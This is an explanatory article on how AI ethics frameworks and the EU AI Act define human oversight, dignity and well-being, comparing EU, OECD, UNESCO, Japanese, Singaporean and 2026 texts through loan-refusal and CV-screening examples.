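# Human oversight, dignity and well-being as principles in AI ethics frameworks

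## What are the three principles, and where did they come from?

An AI ethics framework is a document that states principles for building or using artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, international organisations, companies and professional bodies have published hundreds of them, most since 2016. Some frameworks are voluntary and some are law. Many of the best-known include three principles: AI should be under human oversight, respect human dignity and serve human well-being.

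A refused loan shows what the principles are about. Suppose a customer fills in a bank's online form, software works out a credit score, and the customer receives a refusal within seconds. Credit approval is one of the consequential decisions that organisations increasingly leave to automated systems, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, is the authority that supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data.)

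Someone applying the principle of human oversight would ask whether anyone at the bank reviewed the refusal, understood the score well enough to notice a mistake, and had the authority to reverse the decision. Dignity concerns whether the bank treated the customer as a person entitled to reasons and a hearing or only as a member of a statistical category. Well-being concerns how the refusal affects the customer's life. They might lose a home, or they might avoid a debt they could never have repaid.

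A bank can do well on one of these principles and badly on another. A loan officer might check every refusal carefully but never give customers a reason. A refusal that nobody checked might still leave the customer better off.

### What each principle means

Human oversight means that assigned people monitor an AI system and have the knowledge and power to correct, override or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight must be deliberate, so an organisation must give particular people the job, train them for it and fit the role into its structure. An employee who happens to see an AI system's loan refusals but cannot change them does not provide oversight in this sense. Oversight can take place before a system goes into use or in later audits, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) focuses on the period when the system is running,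 because a person can then still intervene before an output takes effect.

In most AI frameworks, human dignity means intrinsic dignity, the equal worth that every person has simply by being human. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* gives four features that international lawyers commonly associate with it: everyone has it, nobody can lose it, nobody has to earn it, and it takes priority when it conflicts with other considerations. In everyday speech, dignity can also mean status dignity, a standing that depends on rank, conduct or merit and that a person can lose, as when a judge behaves in an undignified way. A bank that respected only status dignity could treat a customer with a poor repayment record as deserving less consideration.

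Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or goods such as health and friendship. All of these differ from customer satisfaction, since a customer may be happy with a loan that later ruins them. Frameworks often extend the term to societies and the natural environment.

The three principles do not appear equally often. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 84 sets of AI guidelines and found dignity in only 13 of them. Well-being fell under the wider heading of beneficence, or doing good, which appeared in 41. They did not count oversight as a principle of its own. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compares about twenty major guidelines and lists 12 under human oversight, control or auditing and 15 under the common good, sustainability or well-being. These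 counts depend heavily on how the researchers grouped the words, so they show only roughly how common each principle is and do not measure its influence.

### The kinds of document

Most frameworks are soft law, meaning published norms that no court or regulator can enforce directly. One example is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. The Commission welcomed the guidelines in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) but stated that they created no new legal obligations. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is also soft law, although governments negotiated it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls it the first intergovernmental standard on AI and revised it in 2023 and 2024.

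A treaty binds the states that ratify it, which then have to act through their own laws and agencies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, took an early step towards an AI treaty in May 2019, when its foreign ministers agreed to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). It opened the resulting convention for signature in 2024. A statute such as the EU AI Act, also passed in 2024, goes further by placing duties directly on companies and public bodies.

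Technical standards set out procedures that engineers can follow and auditors can check. They are usually voluntary unless a contract or law refers to them. The engineers' association IEEE has tried to turn ethical principles into such standards through its *Ethically Aligned Design* initiative. Companies also write rules for themselves, as Google and SAP did in 2018. These rules can shape a product in detail, but the company can usually change them.

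### Older sources of the principles

Dignity came into AI ethics from human rights law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) and several post-war constitutions, including Germany's, made it central, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) derives its rights from "the inherent dignity of the human person". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Declaration was drafted during massive upheaval in the international order, when a unifying moral principle was acutely needed. The principle had to be broad to serve that purpose, and courts have since made it more specific, mainly by linking it to degrading treatment. In international law, dignity is still not an enforceable norm on its own, apart from a ban on "outrages upon personal dignity" in the law of war. The EU names respect for human dignity among its founding values, and the European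 Commission cited those values when it set out its approach to AI in 2019.

The principle of well-being comes from both medical ethics and welfare policy. In medical ethics, doctors have duties to benefit their patients and to avoid harming them, and *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023) traces the corresponding AI principles to this source. The fit is imperfect, because a doctor usually knows whose well-being is at stake, while the AI guidelines that Jobin and colleagues read named customers, "everyone", humanity and even "all sentient creatures" as beneficiaries. In welfare policy, governments try to raise living standards across a population. The OECD puts well-being in the same principle as inclusive growth, sustainable development and lower inequality, which are terms that economic and social ministries use.

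Oversight began as an engineering problem. Researchers spent decades studying how people supervise automatic equipment in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production before Gaube and colleagues, among others, took up the same questions for AI. Engineers also developed scales of automation, from machines that only offer suggestions to machines that act alone. The debate over autonomous weapons later added legal and moral questions.

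Data protection law gave a right to the person affected by the decision, which the engineers had not done. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where the law allows such a decision, they can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. The refused customer may well have a claim, since the EU's Court of Justice has held that even producing a credit score can count as an automated decision.

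These origins still affect how people understand oversight. An engineer tends to see it as a way to prevent accidents, while a data protection lawyer may see it as something owed to the customer even when the machine was right, so the two can want quite different things from the same loan officer.

### Why the documents multiplied between 2016 and 2021

The number of documents on AI principles grew suddenly in the late 2010s. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), part of a yearly survey of the field, cites a count by the AI Ethics Lab in Boston of 117 such documents issued by organisations between 2015 and 2020, and reports that publication by technology companies peaked in 2018. Corrêa and colleagues dated 129 of the 200 documents in their sample to the years 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018.

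Jobin and colleagues suggest the guidelines were a response to rapid growth in AI research and the AI market. Japan also put AI ethics on the agenda of the G7 group of large economies in 2016. That year, journalists reported that COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used people's personal data without consent for political advertising. Corrêa and colleagues offer these events only as possible causes. That caution seems right, because the two 2018 scandals may have added to that year's peak but cannot explain a rise that had already begun.

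A less flattering explanation is that companies wrote principles to avoid regulation. Jobin and colleagues note that critics had suspected this, and Corrêa and colleagues describe an industry that responded to demands for regulation by quickly proposing its own rules. This is probably part of the explanation. But governments issued about as many documents as companies did, and fewer than one in five of the government documents in the larger sample proposed binding rules. Soft law is quicker to write than a statute and needs no parliamentary majority, which must have appealed to officials who did not yet know how to regulate the technology.

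Legislation came later, with the number of AI-related bills on record rising from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021, the year the European Commission proposed what became the AI Act. After 2020, governments also began to write more detailed guidance on putting their principles into practice, according to *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles* (2026). *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026) reports that new guidelines now appear more slowly, though the old ones remain in circulation and people still discuss them.

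### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Frameworks that call for human oversight often describe it with three phrases about a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and produces an output.

With a human in the loop, a person must act before each output takes effect. At the bank, the software would recommend a refusal, and a loan officer would have to sign it before it went out. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The software would send refusals itself while an officer watched and could stop any that looked wrong.

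Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They distinguish the two by what happens if the person does nothing, since a gate halts the process and a switch lets it continue. This difference is easy to miss on the engineers' scales. On one well-known scale, a machine that waits for approval sits just one step below a machine that gives a person a limited time to object. To a busy loan officer the difference is large, because the second machine goes ahead if the officer doesn't respond in time.

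A human in command has a wider power to decide whether and how to use the system. For example, the bank's directors might let software approve small loans but not handle mortgages. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, called for this approach in 2017. In the committee's *Artificial Intelligence*, rapporteur Catelijne Muller explained that people should have technical control and also choose which tasks to hand over to machines.

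The European Commission observed that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", and it did not rank having a human in the loop as the safest of these arrangements. A signature is also weak evidence that an officer thought about the decision. Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate even when it has become routine, and they treat the officer's information, ability and authority as separate matters.

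Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is good reason to doubt it, can turn a sign-off into a formality. For example, a loan officer might notice that the income on file is out of date but confirm the refusal anyway because the software recommended it.

### Four questions to ask of a principle

Almost anyone can agree that a bank should keep its lending software under human oversight. The sentence gives nobody at the bank a task, however. A principle is operationalised when a document answers four questions:

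- Who must act?
- What must they do?
- How is success judged?
- What follows from failure?

In a full set of answers for the bank, the head of credit might have to make sure that when a customer disputes a refusal, a trained officer reviews it within ten days and has the power to reverse it. An auditor would check a sample of the reviews each year against an agreed limit on missed errors. If the bank exceeded the limit, the regulator could fine it or make it stop using the software.

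Few real documents come close to this. The OECD asks "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in a system's life cycle, to put in place safeguards that suit the context, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". This answers the first two questions only loosely. The principle contains no measure of success, and because the text is a recommendation, there is no penalty for ignoring it. More broadly, only 2% of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues examined offered practical tools for carrying out their principles.

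Specialist guidance can fill some of the gaps. In a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, the EDPS (2026) advises organisations to define and document their oversight, support it with training and make it stricter where the risk to people is higher. For the third question, Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. They say this could mean taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, or person and machine together doing better than either alone. An officer could meet the first of these standards and fail the last, so a document that asks only for "effective" oversight leaves the standard undefined.

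The GDPR does better on the other three. The organisation responsible for the decision must provide human intervention when the customer asks for it, and data protection authorities can fine it if it does not. But Article 22 sets no standard for how good the intervention has to be.

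## How precisely do the main documents define the principles?

Discussions of AI principles often return to three documents: the EU expert group's guidelines (2019), the OECD recommendation (2019) and UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), which the organization's member states adopted that November. All three are soft law and include some version of oversight, dignity and well-being, but they explain these terms in very different levels of detail. For example, the EU guidelines explain respect for dignity in one paragraph and UNESCO's text does so in several, while the OECD recommendation only mentions the word.

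### Dignity

The EU expert group based its guidelines on fundamental rights and put dignity first among them. It wrote that every human being has an "intrinsic worth", which neither other people nor new technologies should diminish. It therefore held that people should be treated as moral subjects rather than merely as "objects to be sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated".

Without the word "merely", the group would have ruled out credit scoring altogether, because a bank that calculates credit scores is scoring its customers. With it, the bank may score people as long as it also treats them as moral subjects. The group did not say what that requires, so it could be an explanation, a hearing or only a polite letter. Dignity is also missing from the headings of the seven requirements the group then set for AI systems, so a developer can work through those headings without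 addressing dignity by name.

UNESCO gives the fullest account of dignity. It treats dignity as the foundation of human rights and connects it with the "intrinsic and equal worth" of each person, whatever their race, age, disability or economic condition at birth. It therefore holds that no person or community should be harmed or subordinated at any stage of an AI system's life cycle, and that people who receive care from AI systems, such as children, older people and the ill, should "never be objectified".

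UNESCO gives no test for either harm or objectification. The ban on harm covers economic harm, and almost any refused loan sets the customer back economically. A robot that lifts a patient out of bed handles the body as a load, but so does a nurse with a hoist. Whether the robot objectifies the patient presumably depends on consent, on how the lifting is done and on whether a person is there too, but UNESCO does not specify which of these matters.

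UNESCO's text also uses "dignity" in a second sense. According to a passage about the long term, AI could challenge "humans' special sense of experience and agency", which raises concerns about human worth and dignity. This concern is about how humanity sees itself once machines can do what only people could do before. It has little to do with how a bank treats one customer, but the two ideas are easy to confuse because both are called dignity.

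The OECD recommendation lists dignity among the values that AI actors should respect, between "freedom" and "autonomy of individuals". The list also includes equality, privacy, fairness and social justice. The recommendation does not explain what dignity adds to the other values, but its preamble refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the drafters may have expected human rights law to supply the meaning. They also needed dozens of governments to agree on the text, which is easier when a term is left undefined.

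### Human oversight

The documents define oversight more precisely. The EU expert group's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI describe arrangements with a human in the loop, on the loop and in command. They add that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. A bank that lets its software send refusals directly would have to test that software more than a bank where an officer signs each one, though the guidelines don't specify how much more.

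It also drew up a list of questions for organisations to ask about their own systems, including whether there is a "stop button" or another procedure to abort an operation safely, and whether the organisation has considered the right level of human control. These are useful prompts, but an organisation can complete the list without having a stop procedure or giving much thought to human control.

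In 2024 the OECD changed its example of a safeguard from "capacity for human determination" to "capacity for human agency and oversight". Determination suggests that a person decides, while someone can oversee a system by watching it decide. Both versions introduce the phrase with "such as", so a bank, for example, could choose another suitable safeguard and still follow the recommendation.

In the same revision the OECD added a more concrete provision that there should be mechanisms to override, repair or decommission an AI system safely if it risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". The introduction to the recommendation says "by human interaction" where the provision that governments adopted has "as needed", so an automatic cut-off with no person involved would seem to satisfy the provision. In this provision the OECD also does not specify who must install the mechanisms,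 although it makes AI actors answerable for all its principles in a later paragraph on accountability.

UNESCO came closest to a rule that someone could clearly break. It said that "final human determination should apply" where a decision may involve life and death, or has an impact that is "irreversible or difficult to reverse". In an intensive care unit, software could rank patients by their chance of survival, but a doctor would have to decide who gets the last bed. This seems to require a human in the loop, since a doctor who was only on the loop might be busy elsewhere when the software allocated the bed.

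A later paragraph is softer, banning the handover of life-and-death decisions to AI systems only "as a rule" and allowing people to cede control "in limited contexts" because a system works better. Some exception is surely necessary, since a car's emergency brakes have to act before the driver can. A carmaker could argue that humans made the final determination when they decided to fit the brakes. But an army could argue the same about a weapon that picks its own targets after a commander has switched it on, which many supporters of the rule would most want it to prohibit. The text gives no way to distinguish the two cases.

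The other trigger, difficulty of reversal, is also open to argument. A bank can reverse a mortgage refusal the next morning, but by then the customer may have permanently lost the house to another buyer.

UNESCO uses "oversight" more broadly than the other two organisations, to include "inclusive public oversight" as well as supervision by individuals. It asks states to ensure that ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system can always be attributed to a person or an existing legal entity. This helps determine who is answerable in court, but it doesn't require a person to review the system's decisions. A bank, for example, is a legal entity, so it can be responsible for refusing an application even if no employee reads the refusal.

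UNESCO puts the sentence that would help the refused customer most in its section on transparency, not the one on human oversight. It recommends that people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to make submissions to "a designated staff member" who can "review and correct the decision". This makes a particular person responsible for reviewing the decision and gives them the power to correct it.

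### Well-being

Well-being is the vaguest of the three principles in all these documents. The EU expert group used the heading "societal and environmental well-being" and wrote mostly about energy use, social effects and democracy. Its closest discussion of individual well-being was about systems that people interact with socially, which can improve people's social skills or wear them down and can affect their physical and mental well-being. The group asked for careful monitoring of these effects but did not propose anything to measure.

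The OECD recommendation treats well-being as an indirect result. "Stakeholders" should pursue beneficial outcomes "for people and the planet", for example by enhancing creativity, reducing inequality or protecting nature, and this should in turn invigorate growth, well-being and sustainability. The OECD defines stakeholders as everyone involved in AI systems or affected by them, even indirectly. That includes the refused customer, so on a literal reading the customer has the same duty as the bank to pursue well-being through AI. It is hard to hold anyone to a duty that everyone shares equally. This is less of a problem for the dignity provision, which applies only to AI actors.

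UNESCO says AI systems should enhance people's "quality of life", but it deliberately lets individuals or groups define that phrase for themselves, as long as their definition does not violate human rights or dignity. This is sensible because few people would want an international organisation to decide what makes their lives go well. But it also means nobody can check from outside whether a system has succeeded. An assessor would have to ask the people affected and find a way to handle conflicting answers. For example, an older woman may value living alone with a monitoring system, while her family may think she would be happier in a home with company.

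### Two frameworks from Asia

The Japanese government's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019) also give dignity a leading place, as the first of three basic philosophies, but describe it differently. The concern is that people might depend on AI too much, or that others might use it to control their behaviour for the sake of efficiency. In a society that respects dignity, people use AI as a tool and develop their own abilities with it. On this view, a customer could lose some dignity by letting an app make every financial choice, even if the app was polite, fair and accurate. The EU group's paragraph is about what others do to a person, so it would not obviously cover this case.

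Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020), a voluntary guide for companies, asks an organisation to rate the probability and severity of harm from a decision and place the decision in a four-box grid. Where both are low, as with product recommendations in an online shop, the organisation may leave people out of the loop. Where both are high, it should consider keeping a person in the loop. A bank could therefore treat a small overdraft differently from a mortgage.

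The grid gives a company a procedure, which the OECD and EU texts mostly lack. Its weakness is that the company does the rating, so a lender may rate a refused loan as a minor inconvenience even if the customer considers it much more serious.

### What the surveys counted

These documents are better known than most, so they may not be typical. Four groups of researchers have collected guidelines from the wider field and counted the principles in them. They reach different conclusions, particularly about dignity.

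Jobin and colleagues collected 84 documents by searching the web and following links between documents until April 2019. They coded the relevant passages by hand and sorted the codes into eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents. Dignity appeared in only the 13 mentioned earlier, and only solidarity was rarer. They also reported that the guidelines left dignity undefined, except for one that specified that it belongs to humans and not robots. That is too harsh a judgment of the EU expert group's paragraph on intrinsic worth, but it is accurate for the OECD's list.

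In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) selected 36 prominent documents rather than attempting a complete survey, and sorted 47 principles into eight themes. Human control of technology appeared in 69% of the documents, as did the promotion of human values, a theme that includes human flourishing and benefit to society. Dignity was not one of the themes, but the researchers recorded that 64% of the documents referred to human rights.

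In the Council of Europe's *Towards Regulation of AI Systems* (2020), Ienca and Vayena extended the method of the first survey, which they had co-written, to 116 documents. They found that documents from the Council's member countries mentioned dignity and beneficence more sporadically than documents from elsewhere. This is surprising because dignity is central to European constitutions. Perhaps European drafters thought the law already covered it.

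Corrêa and colleagues found 17 principles in 200 documents from 37 countries. They put dignity and human rights in one category, so that category looks much more common than dignity alone does in the first survey.

Most of the disagreement between the surveys comes from how they define their categories. Suppose a company promises to "respect human rights" and never mentions dignity. Corrêa and colleagues would count the promise under dignity and human rights. Jobin and colleagues would have no reason to count it under dignity, and Fjeld and colleagues would record a reference to human rights. Adding "and dignity" to the promise would raise Jobin and colleagues' count by one but leave Corrêa and colleagues' count unchanged. The samples also differ, and a hand-picked set of prominent documents contains more work by governments and international bodies than a wide search that also brings in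 short company statements.

These counts don't measure precision. A survey that records whether a document mentions dignity counts the OECD's one word the same as UNESCO's several paragraphs. Three of the four surveys also came out before UNESCO adopted its text. But fewer new guidelines are appearing, so the old counts probably still describe much of the guidance in circulation.

### Has the drafting become more precise?

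Two texts from late 2026 offer a test of precision, because their drafters could learn from a decade of earlier attempts. The first is the UN Human Rights Council's Resolution 63/15, adopted without a vote on 6 October 2026. The Council has 47 member states, and its resolutions carry political weight but do not legally bind governments. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the law professor Yuval Shany calls it the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights. The Council had passed resolutions on digital technology in general every two years since 2019.

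The passage on dignity, in the preamble, affirms that "human dignity and human agency should remain central" to the design, development, use and governance of AI. It calls for safeguards including transparency, accountability, "meaningful human oversight" and access to effective remedies. Much of this could have appeared in a 2019 document. "Meaningful" oversight is a stronger requirement than the OECD's "oversight", since it suggests that having a loan officer sign every refusal unread would not be enough. But the word is less precise than UNESCO's rule, and the passage does not name any decisions, such as those about life and death, that a person must make.

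The resolution is more specific about method. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's summary, the preamble calls for human rights due diligence and impact assessments, which help states and businesses find and deal with harmful effects. The operative paragraphs call on states to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules and to take "appropriate measures" against harm. They also allow for different national contexts and capacities. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

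The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December 2026. They grew out of a September meeting of AI leaders that King Charles III convened at a Scottish estate. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed, along with others from government, universities and charities, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

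Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reproduces the ten headings, which touch on all three principles. One heading reads "AI must serve human beings and the environment". The heading nearest to oversight is "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate", which is imprecise enough that two careful reporters took different duties from it. Constantin's *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026) stays closer to the heading and says that humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports a much stronger requirement, that humans must always be in control of the technology. Accountability does not require constant control, since a bank's head of credit can be accountable for refusals that the software sent out overnight, when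 nobody was controlling it.

Dignity appears in a heading about jobs, which says that AI can and should expand "fulfilling work that contributes to human dignity". This is a change from the older documents. A job cannot add to intrinsic dignity, so dignity here makes more sense as self-respect or something close to status dignity. It is reasonable to care about this, but it does not protect the refused customer.

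It is fairer to judge the document by its publisher's aim than by its headings. The Ditchley Foundation states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". It offers values and limits "against which we might judge our choices", and leaves open some large philosophical questions, including what it means for humans to no longer be the only source of advanced intelligence. At the launch, Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was engineers' job to turn the principles into practice. For Lazar, this means being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system, and being equipped to intervene when something goes wrong. These points answer the first two of the four questions, but Lazar was describing work still to be done.

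On this evidence, general statements of principle have not become more precise since 2021, with the modest exception of the OECD's 2024 provision on overriding systems. Drafters who want precision may have turned to laws and technical standards, and kept broad declarations for their most suitable use, getting many parties to agree in public.

### The four questions applied

The table applies the four questions to what each document contains on human oversight, the principle that drafters have specified most.

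| Document | Who must act? | What must they do? | How is success judged? | What follows from failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's guidelines (2019) | Those who develop, deploy or use AI | Choose a form of oversight, and test more where people can oversee less | Organisations answer questions about their own systems, with no pass mark | No penalty |
| OECD recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | AI actors | Adopt safeguards such as oversight, and make it possible to override a system | No measure for oversight | No penalty, though governments have made a political commitment |
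| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | States, companies and public institutions | Keep the final decision with a person where life is at stake or the effects are hard to reverse | Impact assessments, with no limit on errors | Whatever each state's own law provides |
| Japan's social principles (2019) | Society as a whole, including government and developers | Let people decide for themselves how to use AI | No measure | No penalty |
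| Singapore's model framework (2020) | The organisation that uses the system | Rate the probability and severity of harm, then choose the level of human involvement | The organisation's own rating | No penalty |
| Resolution 63/15 (2026) | States and businesses | Promote "meaningful human oversight" | "Meaningful" has no stated threshold | No legal penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles (2026) | Companies and governments | Keep humans accountable "where stakes are ultimate" | They judge their own choices | No penalty |

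The UNESCO row is the strongest, and for the refused customer it gives a fairly good answer to the first question. The state must make sure that somebody is legally responsible, and the bank must designate a staff member the customer can turn to.

The second is also partly clear. The bank should give its reasons, and the staff member must be able to review the refusal and correct it. Whether a person should have made the original decision depends on whether a refusal counts as "difficult to reverse". A customer who has just lost a house would say it does, but the bank would probably disagree.

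On the third question, UNESCO asks states to introduce impact assessments that identify risks to human rights and ways to prevent them. It has also undertaken to develop a method for these assessments and help interested states use it. An assessment could show that the bank has thought about wrongful refusals, but it would not show how many of these the reviewer may miss before the oversight counts as a failure.

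The customer has to look outside the document to answer the fourth question. UNESCO recommends an "effective remedy" against discrimination and biased decisions by algorithms, but its member states apply the recommendation "on a voluntary basis", through "whatever legislative or other measures may be required". If the customer's country has passed no such measure, the bank can ignore the recommendation without legal consequences. The EU has passed one, the AI Act, and Article 14 requires human oversight of certain systems, including many used to assess people's creditworthiness.

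## What must human oversight achieve under the EU AI Act?

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if its purpose appears on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control, or if it plays a safety role in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the loan example, the provider is the company that sells the scoring software and the deployer is the bank. In July 2026, the EU agreed to delay these duties until December 2027.

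### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most for the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. For example, a company that sells credit-scoring software can't rely on loan officers to correct bad scores instead of meeting those requirements.

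This is mostly the engineer's idea of oversight, although the mention of fundamental rights brings in some of the lawyer's concerns. Article 14 does not entitle the refused customer to speak to the overseer, a right that comes from the GDPR instead.

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software company could make the system hold back every borderline refusal until a loan officer has opened the file, or it could just state in the instructions that an officer should check such refusals. An instruction is cheaper for the company and much easier for a busy bank to neglect, but the Act's wording does not clearly favour built-in measures.

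### Five things an overseer must be able to do

The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
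- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state

The Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to show that they resist it. A provider could argue that a warning on the login screen is enough, even if loan officers routinely dismiss it.

Stopping a system affects all its outputs, whereas overriding affects only one, and stopping can itself cause harm. If the bank stops its scoring software, applications are delayed. If an operator stops software that manages a city's gas supply, which is also on the high-risk list, homes could lose their heating. This is presumably why the Act calls for systems to halt in a safe state rather than simply switch off.

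None of the five abilities requires a person to approve each output. A loan officer must be able to reverse a refusal, but the software may send it before the officer reviews it. A human on the loop therefore seems to satisfy Article 14 for most high-risk systems, though Article 22 of the GDPR separately restricts purely automated decisions.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, such as by matching faces on a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the deployer cannot act without that confirmation. Each person must examine the images, so a second guard who only initials the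 first guard's form does not meet the requirement.

However, the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. The rule could therefore apply more strictly to a stadium looking for banned supporters than to the police.

Another provision partly makes up for this. When police use such a system to search recorded footage for a suspect, they generally need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours. They also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based on the match alone. Someone must therefore look at other evidence too, though this can be a single officer.

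### What the deployer must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, similarly explains that providers supply the basic tools for oversight and deployers then find suitable people to use them.

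A loan officer who understands the score but needs a manager's signature to reverse a refusal arguably lacks authority. Support is harder to define. An officer who has to check 300 refusals in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each, which is hardly enough to read a file. But Article 26 sets no maximum caseload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, organisations often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight and assume that is enough. Such a chart doesn't show whether the person assigned to oversight can do it well.

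Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank meets the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. The bank must also tell the customer that it is using a high-risk system to help decide on the loan.

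Some deployers, including lenders that score individuals, must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. The Commission is inviting comments until January 2027 on a draft template for this assessment, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The Act also contains a general duty on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also delayed the high-risk rules, softened this duty. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. They now have to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement for overseers in Article 26 did not change, so a bank still has to meet a higher standard for the officer who checks refusals than for its marketing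 staff.

### Penalties

A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its global annual turnover, according to Standard Intelligence's *Deployer handbook*. *Art. 14 Human Oversight*, from myctrl.tools, gives the same maximum for breaches of Article 14.

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, and the 2026 amendment extended this to "small mid-caps", the next size up. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million. These are maximums, and member states write the detailed penalty rules, which may include warnings.

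### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter a ranked list. An employer uses it to fill a nursing post with 400 applicants, and the recruiter interviews people from the top 20. The employer might assume the tool is not high-risk because the recruiter makes the decision.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject this argument. A system's intended purpose determines whether it is on the high-risk list, and a person's involvement does not change that purpose. In one of the Commission's examples, which is almost the same as this tool, recruiters can review and override the rankings, but the system is still high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a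 provider can't use it to avoid that classification.

There is a narrow exemption for systems that do only minor tasks. A tool that converts CVs to a common file format, or sorts degrees into standard categories without weighing them, may qualify. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasons. A tool that profiles people can never qualify. Profiling includes evaluating people's likely performance at work, so the vendor of a scoring tool has little room to claim the exemption.

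The table shows how the duties might divide in this case.

| Matter | Vendor (provider) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the tool | Explains known weaknesses, such as low scores for people with career breaks | Trains the recruiter to look out for them |
| Automation bias | Designs the screen and instructions to keep the recruiter aware of it | Chooses a competent recruiter and provides the support needed to check the list |
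| Meaning of a score | Gives the recruiter the means to see what a score rests on | Makes sure the recruiter can use them |
| Overriding | Lets the recruiter open any CV and disregard the ranking | Gives the recruiter authority to interview someone ranked low |
| Stopping | Builds in a way to halt the tool safely | Suspends use if the tool appears to present a risk, and reports it |
| Informing people | Supplies instructions for use | Tells applicants about the tool, and tells staff and their representatives if it will also be used on them |

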